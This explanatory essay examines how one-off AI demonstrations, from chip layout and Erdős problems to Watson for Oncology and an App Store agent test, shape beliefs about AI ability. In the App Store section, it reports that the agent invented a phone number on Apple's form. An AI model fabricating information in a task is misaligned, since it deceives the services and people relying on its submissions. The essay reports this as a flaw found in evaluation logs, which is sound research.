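Simulated annealing and human designers still did better than Google's program, and used much less computing power. Cheng's team was probably running the program correctly, because its score on Google's own design was about the same as the one Google had published. But the team had also improved its version of simulated annealing, raising its scores by up to 26 percent. Part of the gap is therefore due to comparing Google's program with a stronger version of simulated annealing than Google used in 2021.

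Google's best evidence comes from its own products. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the program, now called AlphaChip, has laid out a growing share of three generations of Google's AI chips. The chip company MediaTek has announced plans to use it too. This is good evidence that AlphaChip produces usable layouts, and presumably Google would not keep using a tool that made its chips worse. But outsiders cannot rerun Google's comparisons on those chips, or see what simulated annealing would have done with the same blocks.

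The existence claim is therefore much better supported than the superiority claim. The critics have the better evidence on designs that outsiders can test, but whether the method is superior on Google's own chips remains open. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how well the method scales or how much Google's pre-training helps.

Other researchers have built on the idea. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists seven later methods that learn to place macros. Such work could show that reinforcement learning is good at this task even if the 2021 program was not. But Cheng and colleagues criticize most of the later studies they reviewed for using old contest designs and not measuring the speed and power use of the finished layout.

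### The materials paper that MIT disavowed

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about an AI tool in the laboratory of a large, unnamed American company. It described an almost ideal experiment in which the company gave 1,018 scientists a tool that suggested recipes for new materials. Teams received the tool in random order, in three waves from May 2022, so he could compare scientists who had it with similar scientists who were still waiting. He reported that the tool led to 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patent filings and 17 percent more product prototypes.

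The paper became influential almost immediately. A witness cited it in testimony to Congress, *Nature* featured it, and two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it in *The Wall Street Journal*. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed both economists with doubts in January 2025. The tool seemed to him too good for 2022. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and could not see why either would keep such a success quiet.

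Acemoglu and Autor took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. In May, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion and said that the author was no longer at MIT. Privacy law prevented it from disclosing the committee's findings.

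Toner-Rodgers gave other students a different explanation, according to Dugan and Lahart. He said that the data were real, but that he had faked an agreement to use them after the company tried to pull out. Corning and 3M told the reporters that they had not run the experiment or given him data. Dugan and Lahart also compared two drafts from 2024. The number of teams fell from 421 in April to 221 in September, and the share of idea generation done by AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57 percent.

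Larger samples and confidence intervals offer no protection here. The paper reported a large randomised trial with tiny p-values, but p-values are meaningful only if somebody actually made the observations. Suspicious readers asked whether the study was plausible. The Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud* (2025) describes a critic who read the whole paper, including its appendices, and raised problems months before MIT's statement. Among other things, he asked whether a first-year student would have had time to classify 3,000 sets of laboratory notes from unfamiliar technical fields.

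On the day of MIT's statement, a blogger trained in materials science listed warning signs in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*. Almost every result was clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a study of a real workplace. The paper also used one scale of novelty for metals, polymers and other materials whose structures are hard to compare. The blogger thought reviewers at an economics journal might have missed these problems because spotting them required knowledge of the science. The warning signs are easier to see in hindsight, though, and some honest studies also have neat results.

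Given MIT's statement, the paper no longer counts as evidence that AI tools speed up materials research. Anyone who raised their estimate of these tools because of the paper should return to their earlier estimate, but go no lower, since the statement is not evidence that the tools don't speed up research.

### GPT-5 and the open Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

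In October 2025 a post on X reported that GPT-5 had "solved" Erdős Problem 339 by finding a 20-year-old solution. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had done something similar for ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, changed the claim when he announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts.

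Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" only meant that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. Weil deleted his post. The correction took days, while those in the other three cases took months or years. The relevant papers were public, and Bloom knew what his label meant.

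Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", but the first post had described a search for existing work, and Weil later changed that description. GPT-5 had demonstrated a useful ability by finding ten forgotten solutions that the keeper of the list had missed.

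On Christmas morning, a student named Kevin Barreto posted what he and his friend and collaborator Liam Price believed was the first solution by a language model to an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours, another user found that Erdős himself had solved it in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes Barreto asking everyone to search the literature more carefully, as "someone who has fallen for this twice now".

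By January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution, and Barreto used another AI tool to check the proof by computer. Weil had been wrong about the ten problems, but the conclusion that language models could not solve open problems, if drawn from his mistake, was out of date in less than three months.

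Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 problems marked as open. The team had solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. Without a thorough literature search, it could have announced thirteen new solutions, nine of them mislabelled in the same way as GPT-5's.

### The unit distance problem

OpenAI's next major claim concerned a well-known problem. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edges has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs.

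A finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. Because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point in a large grid, except near the edges, has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance equals one unit gives about 8n pairs for n points. Erdős extended this idea by choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways. The number of pairs then grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. He conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

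On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, which is enough to refute the conjecture, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement matters only for enormous sets, since n^0.014 is about 1.2 for a million points. The construction replaces the square grid with points from more complicated number systems. Erdős's approach uses more and more primes within one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and moved to larger and larger systems.

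OpenAI handled this claim differently from the one in October. Before the announcement, Sellke and a colleague asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof. Litt was soon convinced it was correct. On the day of the announcement, he and eight other outside mathematicians, including Bloom, published a simplified proof with their comments. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) also traced which ideas were already in the literature, and found important precedents that the model's paper had not properly cited, but no earlier solution. There was little doubt that the problem had been open, since Noga Alon believed every mathematician in the field had thought about it.

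Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading mathematics journal "without any hesitation". He had misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the same group of experts could have found the counterexample in a similar time if asked to look for one. But most people believed the conjecture and had little reason to try.

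OpenAI had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement does not give the number of failures. Reporting only a success does not affect whether the proof is valid, but it leaves the model's reliability unknown. Wood warned that a celebrated success does not show how often AI has produced incorrect proofs, and that it may be easier for a model to convince people than to be right.

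In May 2026, Google DeepMind published a success rate for a different system, reporting that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5 percent) at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI announced solutions to three more Erdős problems on August 1. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark that Epoch created from the problems to make such results easier to compare. At the time of that announcement, Bloom's site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them still unsolved.

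## How people move from one performance to a belief about ability

Mathematicians could check every step of the unit distance proof, but they could learn little from it about what else OpenAI's model could do. They could have guessed much more about a person who had found the same proof. Someone who disproves a famous conjecture can almost certainly pass an undergraduate algebra exam and count the letters in a word. Such guesses are usually right because people who do well at one task tend to do well at others, and they generally master easy tasks before hard ones. Observers make the same guesses about machines, whose abilities follow a different pattern.

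### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people confuse performance, which is success at a particular task, with competence, which is the wider ability we would expect of a person who succeeded at it. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he gave the example of chess programs that could beat any human player but could not explain why a move was good. Another example was a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. It could not have told a robot where to reach to pick up the baby, and a collage of baby parts could have fooled it.

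The first law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* is that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". Brooks has also applied the idea to language models. People who use language fluently can usually reason too, so observers assume that a fluent program can.

Brooks made one claim about observers and another about machines, and the claim about machines has become outdated faster. By 2017, programs could outline each object in a photograph. Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, but the models that Zeng and colleagues later ran on ARC-AGI-3 wrote programs describing unfamiliar games and checked them against what happened in the games. So the fact that a machine lacks some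 related ability today is poor evidence that it will still lack it in a few years. The claim about observers is easier to test, and several groups have run experiments on it.

### How one result changes beliefs

People reveal the most about their ability when they succeed at a hard task or fail at an easy one. For example, if a strong student solves 60 percent of hard problems and 95 percent of easy ones, while a weak student solves 10 percent and 80 percent, the strong student is six times as likely to solve a hard problem but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak student is four times as likely to fail an easy problem but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one.

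These are also the AI results the public sees most often. Companies demonstrate AI on tasks people find hard, and users share its failures on tasks people find easy.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people judge AI the way they judge a student. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly. It failed about as often on questions people found easy as on those they found hard.

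Participants expected something different. On average, they gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance on the easiest questions and 65 percent on the hardest. About 800 people then estimated its chance on one hard question, saw whether it had succeeded on a different question, and estimated again:

- After a success, people who had seen ChatGPT solve a hard question raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points more than people who had seen it solve an easy one.
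- After a failure, people who had seen it fail an easy question lowered their estimates by about 5 points more than people who had seen it fail a hard one.

These figures come from multiplying Dreyfuss and Raux's regression slopes by the difference in difficulty. Each has a margin of error of about 4 points. The same calculation gives about 16 and 11 points for participants who judged another person.

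Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest a simpler explanation, which may partly account for the larger effect of success on hard questions. Participants always had to predict performance on a hard question, and another hard question was more similar to it than an easy one was. Similarity can't explain the effect of failures, because failures on easy questions lowered predictions more than failures on hard ones.

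Participants could not have known that ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the questions, and their first guess, that it would struggle with the hard ones, was reasonable. A second experiment tested whether people would abandon this guess after seeing evidence against it. Each of 117 participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to an AI or a randomly chosen person, and saw each result. The AI solved 66 percent of both easy and hard questions, while people solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard questions.

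When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 34 percent of participants ended by giving it both kinds of question, compared with 15 percent when it was presented as a "black box". This mistake lowered the expected score only from 72 to 66 percent. In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants also overused the AI less when it was presented as a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them had misjudged which questions people would find hard.

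### Parents and a chatbot's odd mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field study with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its answers are good, but it sometimes answers a different question. If someone asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

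The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for half the parents and strange ones for the other half. Other parents had rated the two sets as equally useless. The strange mistakes reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable ones.

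Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its quality cannot explain the difference between them. The effect on later use is less certain because so few people went on to ask Dewey a question, about 6 (1.3 percent) in one group and about 15 (3.3 percent) in the other.

### What people expect from the next question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied generalisation across a much wider range of subjects. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate.

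Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change someone's. People generalised fairly consistently, and BERT, a small language model, could often predict from the text of the two questions whether someone would revise an estimate. It also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of the time) than after a right one (32 percent).

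Vafa and colleagues used these judgements in a formal model of how people use AI. In their model, users choose the questions based on what they have seen the AI do, whereas an ordinary benchmark counts correct answers to questions fixed in advance. The AI's success rate in the model therefore depends on users' beliefs as well as the AI's ability.

A better AI can produce worse results if its user overestimates what it can do. Suppose one AI can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and gives it only arithmetic, so it never fails. Another AI can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do all three. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it fails a third of the time, even though it can do everything the first AI can and more.

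To test for this effect in real systems, the researchers compared the beliefs BERT predicted people would hold with the answers of eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, the predicted beliefs matched GPT-4's answers best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. The researchers then weighted wrong answers 99 times as heavily, to represent a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 percent confident in its answer. GPT-4 came last, with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can create false confidence and do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

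The evidence for that conclusion is weak. All eight scores lie within 0.013 of each other and come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. With this weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong, and that confidence averages a little over 60 percent for every model. The score also adjusts for the number of wrong answers, so making fewer does not raise GPT-4's score. The result suggests that people anticipate GPT-4's mistakes no better than those of much weaker models, but it does not show that they would encounter more mistakes by using GPT-4.

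One-off demonstrations may mislead partly because people expect an AI to be about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how either another person or an AI had done on the same questions. The researchers chose AI systems whose scores in each topic were close to the people's.

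Two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after each of 16 rounds. At the end of the experiment, they still believed that the AI's abilities in the four topics were much more closely correlated than a person's, and they still underestimated the gap between its best and worst topics. They noticed some of the differences, so they were not treating intelligence as a single quantity.

### When easy mistakes made little difference

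A more recent experiment did not find the expected penalty for mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The researchers had preregistered their predictions.

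Seeing more failures lowered people's bids, from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. People who had seen failures on easy tasks bid about a cent less than people who had seen failures on hard ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The confidence interval excludes a difference of five cents, which the researchers had chosen as the smallest that would matter in practice, but a smaller effect remains possible.

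Several differences between the studies could reconcile these results:

- Participants saw ten attempts, followed by a summary, whereas people in the earlier studies saw only one result from ChatGPT or five answers from Dewey. The number of failures was obvious, and so was the pattern, so people may have had less need to guess from human difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people accept an unusual pattern of mistakes if they can see it clearly.
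- A failure to draw a simple diagram may not seem absurd in the way that recommending baby food to someone who wants a car seat does.
- Beliefs may change without affecting what people will pay. Easy failures did lower participants' general expectations of AI more than hard failures did. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dewey's strange mistakes also changed which link parents chose.
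- By 2026 more people may have known that AI makes odd mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

People can also underreact to single results. In an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did three tasks with the same simulated AI, which was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about images. After each answer, people adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies.

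They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would instead start each task afresh. That standard seems too strict, because a system's accuracy on one task is often some evidence about its accuracy on another, particularly for a user who knows nothing else about the system.

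The findings are compatible if people learn too little about the task they observe but apply what they do learn too widely. A single demonstration would then modestly change their beliefs about many tasks. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and most of these experiments involved small sums of money and lasted minutes. Organisations can make the same kind of mistake in much larger decisions, even over several years and with expert advice.

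### From a quiz show to cancer treatment

The day after the last episode of Watson's *Jeopardy!* match in February 2011, IBM announced that it would adapt the system for medicine, working with the software company Nuance and two university medical schools. The plan seemed plausible because Watson could find answers in a huge body of text, and doctors cannot read everything published about cancer.

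A *Jeopardy!* clue has one correct answer, and IBM had thousands of old clues with answers to train Watson on. A patient's record, by contrast, contains abbreviations, gaps and contradictions, and experts may disagree about the best treatment. Watson's developers knew that it would need substantial changes. In *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), David Ferrucci and colleagues described how they adapted its content, training and functions, and tested it on questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition for trainee doctors. This was a sensible first step, but it still tested Watson on quiz questions rather than patient records.

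IBM developed two separate cancer systems with leading hospitals. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York helped train Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in several countries. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor and announced it in 2013 as part of a campaign to end cancer.

The MD Anderson project began in 2012 with a six-month, $2.4 million contract with IBM. The University of Texas System's auditors reported in November 2016 that MD Anderson had extended the contract twelve times and paid IBM $39.2 million. The hospital's payments to all outside firms for the project came to $62.1 million, not counting its own staff's time. The hospital had tested the system, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, in pilots but never used it in routine care. It had also switched to new patient records software, and nobody had updated the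 Oncology Expert Advisor to work with it.

Most of the auditors' criticisms were about management. They found that the project had bypassed normal purchasing procedures and that some consultants' fees were just below the level that required board approval. They stated that their findings were not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or how well it worked, yet people often cite the audit as proof that Watson failed at medicine.

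The evidence about Watson for Oncology bears more directly on its ability, but it is mixed. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that its suggestions agreed with the decisions of an Indian panel of cancer specialists in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. Agreement with doctors does not show that patients did better. The medical news site *STAT* reported in 2018 that doctors had trained the system on hypothetical patients, at most several hundred for each cancer, and that IBM's internal documents described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. Customers who expected it to find treatments by reading the medical literature were largely getting the preferences of the doctors who had trained it.

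IBM spent about $4 billion on companies that held medical data and images. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion.

It is hard to say how much of this the television win caused. By the time IBM recorded the match in January 2011, a month before the broadcast, it had been discussing medical uses of the technology for years and would probably have tried them without the win. The win gave the products a famous name and made IBM's claims about medicine easier to believe. It may also have helped persuade hospitals to commit money before anyone had shown that the system improved care, but nobody knows what MD Anderson would have done without it.

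The purchasing failures and the change of records system could have ruined a project with any technology. Buying companies that later lose value is also an ordinary business failure, which *Jeopardy!* does little to explain. The mistake that best fits Brooks's distinction is that IBM and its customers expected success at answering quiz questions to carry over to recommending treatment, and spent heavily before testing whether it did.

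### One failure as proof of inability

Watson also made a famous mistake in its match. At the end of the first game, the contestants had to name a U.S. city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. Jennings and Rutter answered Chicago, and Watson answered Toronto.

A person who answered "Toronto" to a question about U.S. cities would seem not to know which country Toronto is in. Watson's developers said it had learned to give little weight to category titles, because on *Jeopardy!* they are often a poor guide to the answer. Its confidence was also low, and it bet only $947 of its $36,681. Watson won the match the next evening, so it would have been wrong to conclude from this mistake that it was bad at answering questions.

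The experiments suggest that people are prone to both this error and its opposite. When ChatGPT failed easy questions, people lowered their estimates of its chances on hard ones, although its performance on the two was unrelated. Dewey lost potential users because of strange mistakes, although parents rated most of its answers highly useful. Anthis and colleagues also cite earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake abandon it more readily than they would a human adviser. In other studies, people trusted algorithms more than human judgement, so neither error is universal.

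In a well-known recent example, some language models failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Dreyfuss and Raux contrast this with ChatGPT passing an exam from a business school's master's course. Language models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so spelling questions depend on information they do not receive directly. The failure was a good reason not to trust those models with similar questions, but it was poor evidence about whether they could analyse a business problem.

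People can also mistake a temporary failure for a permanent one, particularly when academic papers report tests of models that companies have already replaced. Brooks gave the older example of backpropagation, a method for training neural networks. It succeeded in deep learning thirty years after its invention, and in the meantime many researchers were sure it had no future. Brooks pointed out that they were wrong, though he thought they could easily have been right.

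It would likewise be wrong to conclude from Watson for Oncology's troubles that AI cannot help cancer doctors. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) compared standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, with AI-supported screening. AI-supported screening detected 244 cancers, compared with 203 for standard screening, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer scans to read. The trial does not vindicate Watson for Oncology, because reading scans is a different task from recommending treatment.

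## When one demonstration is enough

One case is enough to show that something can happen, or to refute a universal claim, such as that no program can solve a certain problem or that a program never behaves in a certain way. But someone still has to show that the case is genuine. With a match or a video, that usually means trusting the people who staged it. Anyone can check some outputs, however, without access to the system or trust in its developer, as two mathematical results from 2026 illustrate.

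### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that take several numbers, which may be complex, and return the same number of new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, one can calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. Where it isn't zero, the rule sends neighbouring points to different places, so someone who knows roughly where a point started can use the result to work out exactly where. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, every starting point can be worked out from its result alone.

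On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. It turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the verification extremely quick. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the three points with school arithmetic. At the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two formulas give zero. The rule has no inverse because the result alone isn't enough to tell which of the three points it came from.

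The determinant takes more algebra, but a computer can calculate it with the few lines of code on the web page *Jacobian conjecture solution*. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day as the announcement, also verifies the example using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case is still open.

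Tao thought that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a rule. Its formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had about 1,300 non-constant terms. All of them cancel, even though three general formulas of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao also made the example less mysterious by explaining that it is a disguised version of polynomial multiplication. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, one for each linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs of polynomials to the same cubic.

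None of these checks shows how the AI found the rule. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the rule. The formulas would be the same however many attempts Fable made and however much human help it had. Anyone can check that the conjecture is false, but they have to rely on Alpöge, whose employer sells the AI, for the claim that it did much of the work.

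### A proof of 17 million lines

In November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which gives the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that mathematicians see claimed proofs every year and almost all are wrong. This one came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones.

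A computer check still leaves a few ways to go wrong. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof one day after its release. They had checked four things:

- The statement is correct. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
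- The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The checkers also read an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

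Mathematicians outside Anthropic ran their own checks. Sutherland reported most of his results on the day of the announcement, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks. As with the solution of checkers, a reproduction is enough here because the claim is about the proof, not what Claude would do next time.

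Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they could explain it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, and it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The lack of a full explanation is a loss for mathematics, at least for now, but it does not weaken the existence claim.

The proof gives little information about Claude's success rate. Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in August, in which Claude produced a partial result but did not resolve the hypothesis. One failure and one success do not give a rate unless someone also counts the other attempts. It is also unclear how much of the work humans did. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that his guidance mattered, at least early on.

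None of this matters for the theorem, where pass@k is the relevant measure and a low success rate only makes success more expensive. But a mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt on another problem would want to know the success rate, the cost and how much expert guidance to expect.

### Open-world evaluations

Most useful work can't be checked so thoroughly. Researchers usually test AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, on benchmarks of many automatically graded tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate ability, because developers can train a model for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically. Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human, or because a button does not respond, even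 though it could have done the rest of the task.

A person could remove such obstacles in one long test but not in hundreds. Long tests can also be expensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and few researchers could afford to repeat that hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are needed to measure average performance, but not to find out the most an agent can do. They therefore recommend open-world evaluations alongside benchmarks.

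They also think these evaluations give early warning. An ability that appears only with a large budget and some human help may soon be cheap and common, so even one expensive success gives companies and governments time to prepare. The history of o3 supports this, since another model beat its best puzzle score about a year later at a tiny fraction of the cost.

For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than the paperwork, which includes obtaining certificates, publishing a privacy policy and completing Apple's forms. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in a harness called OpenClaw, with its own virtual computer and accounts. The researchers first did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple.

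In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to intervene five times. Four interventions were unavoidable because Apple's rules or the researchers' safeguards required a person, or because OpenClaw crashed. The fifth was the agent's fault, since it lost track of login details it already had. It asked for help, and when the team prompted it, it found a stored key that let it continue.

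The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The rest went to checking whether Apple had replied, which cost so much partly because the researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of every thirty. During the wait, without being told to, the agent began delegating these checks and keeping shorter notes, and its costs fell from $35 an hour to $3.

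The logs also showed a problem that wasn't visible from the result. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for a real one. The researchers may have encouraged this by telling it they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and the picture advertising it had visible formatting errors.

This was one success in one full attempt, so it rules out only very low success rates. But a low rate would not protect Apple from spam. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, a spammer would still spend only about $250 on building and submitting apps for each one published, assuming the spammer checked for replies cheaply and Apple did not close the account after the first few rejections. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it.

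Other researchers may be unable to reproduce a single demonstration exactly, and its result cannot be used to rank agents, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between two different agents. A success under favourable conditions is also weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Judging the work takes experts and a lot of time, and even careful readers may miss something in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Tests that use the internet are hard to compare over time, since a later agent may find information that an earlier one could not.

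Human help makes success harder to define. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on OpenClaw rather than the agent was a judgement call. The quality of the product can also make success hard to define. Anthropic's compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system, but the code it produced was less efficient than code from a standard compiler with its optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts compared Anthropic's compiler with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with what a professional would deliver. The experiment supports the claim that agents can write a working compiler, but not that they can replace an expert.

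### Acting on a single dangerous case

Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple on the basis of one app. The same reasoning is more persuasive when a single success could do serious harm, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. If an agent does something dangerous once in every thousand runs, a test of 100 runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time, but a company that ran the agent 100,000 times should expect about 100 cases.

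One observed case of a behavior shows that its rate is above zero, at least under the conditions of the test. Measuring the rate more precisely takes time, and further cases may do damage in the meantime. A precaution is worthwhile if its drawbacks are smaller than the harm it is expected to prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. When the harm is large and a precaution is easy to take, such as disconnecting a test from the internet, even a very uncertain estimate is enough to justify acting.

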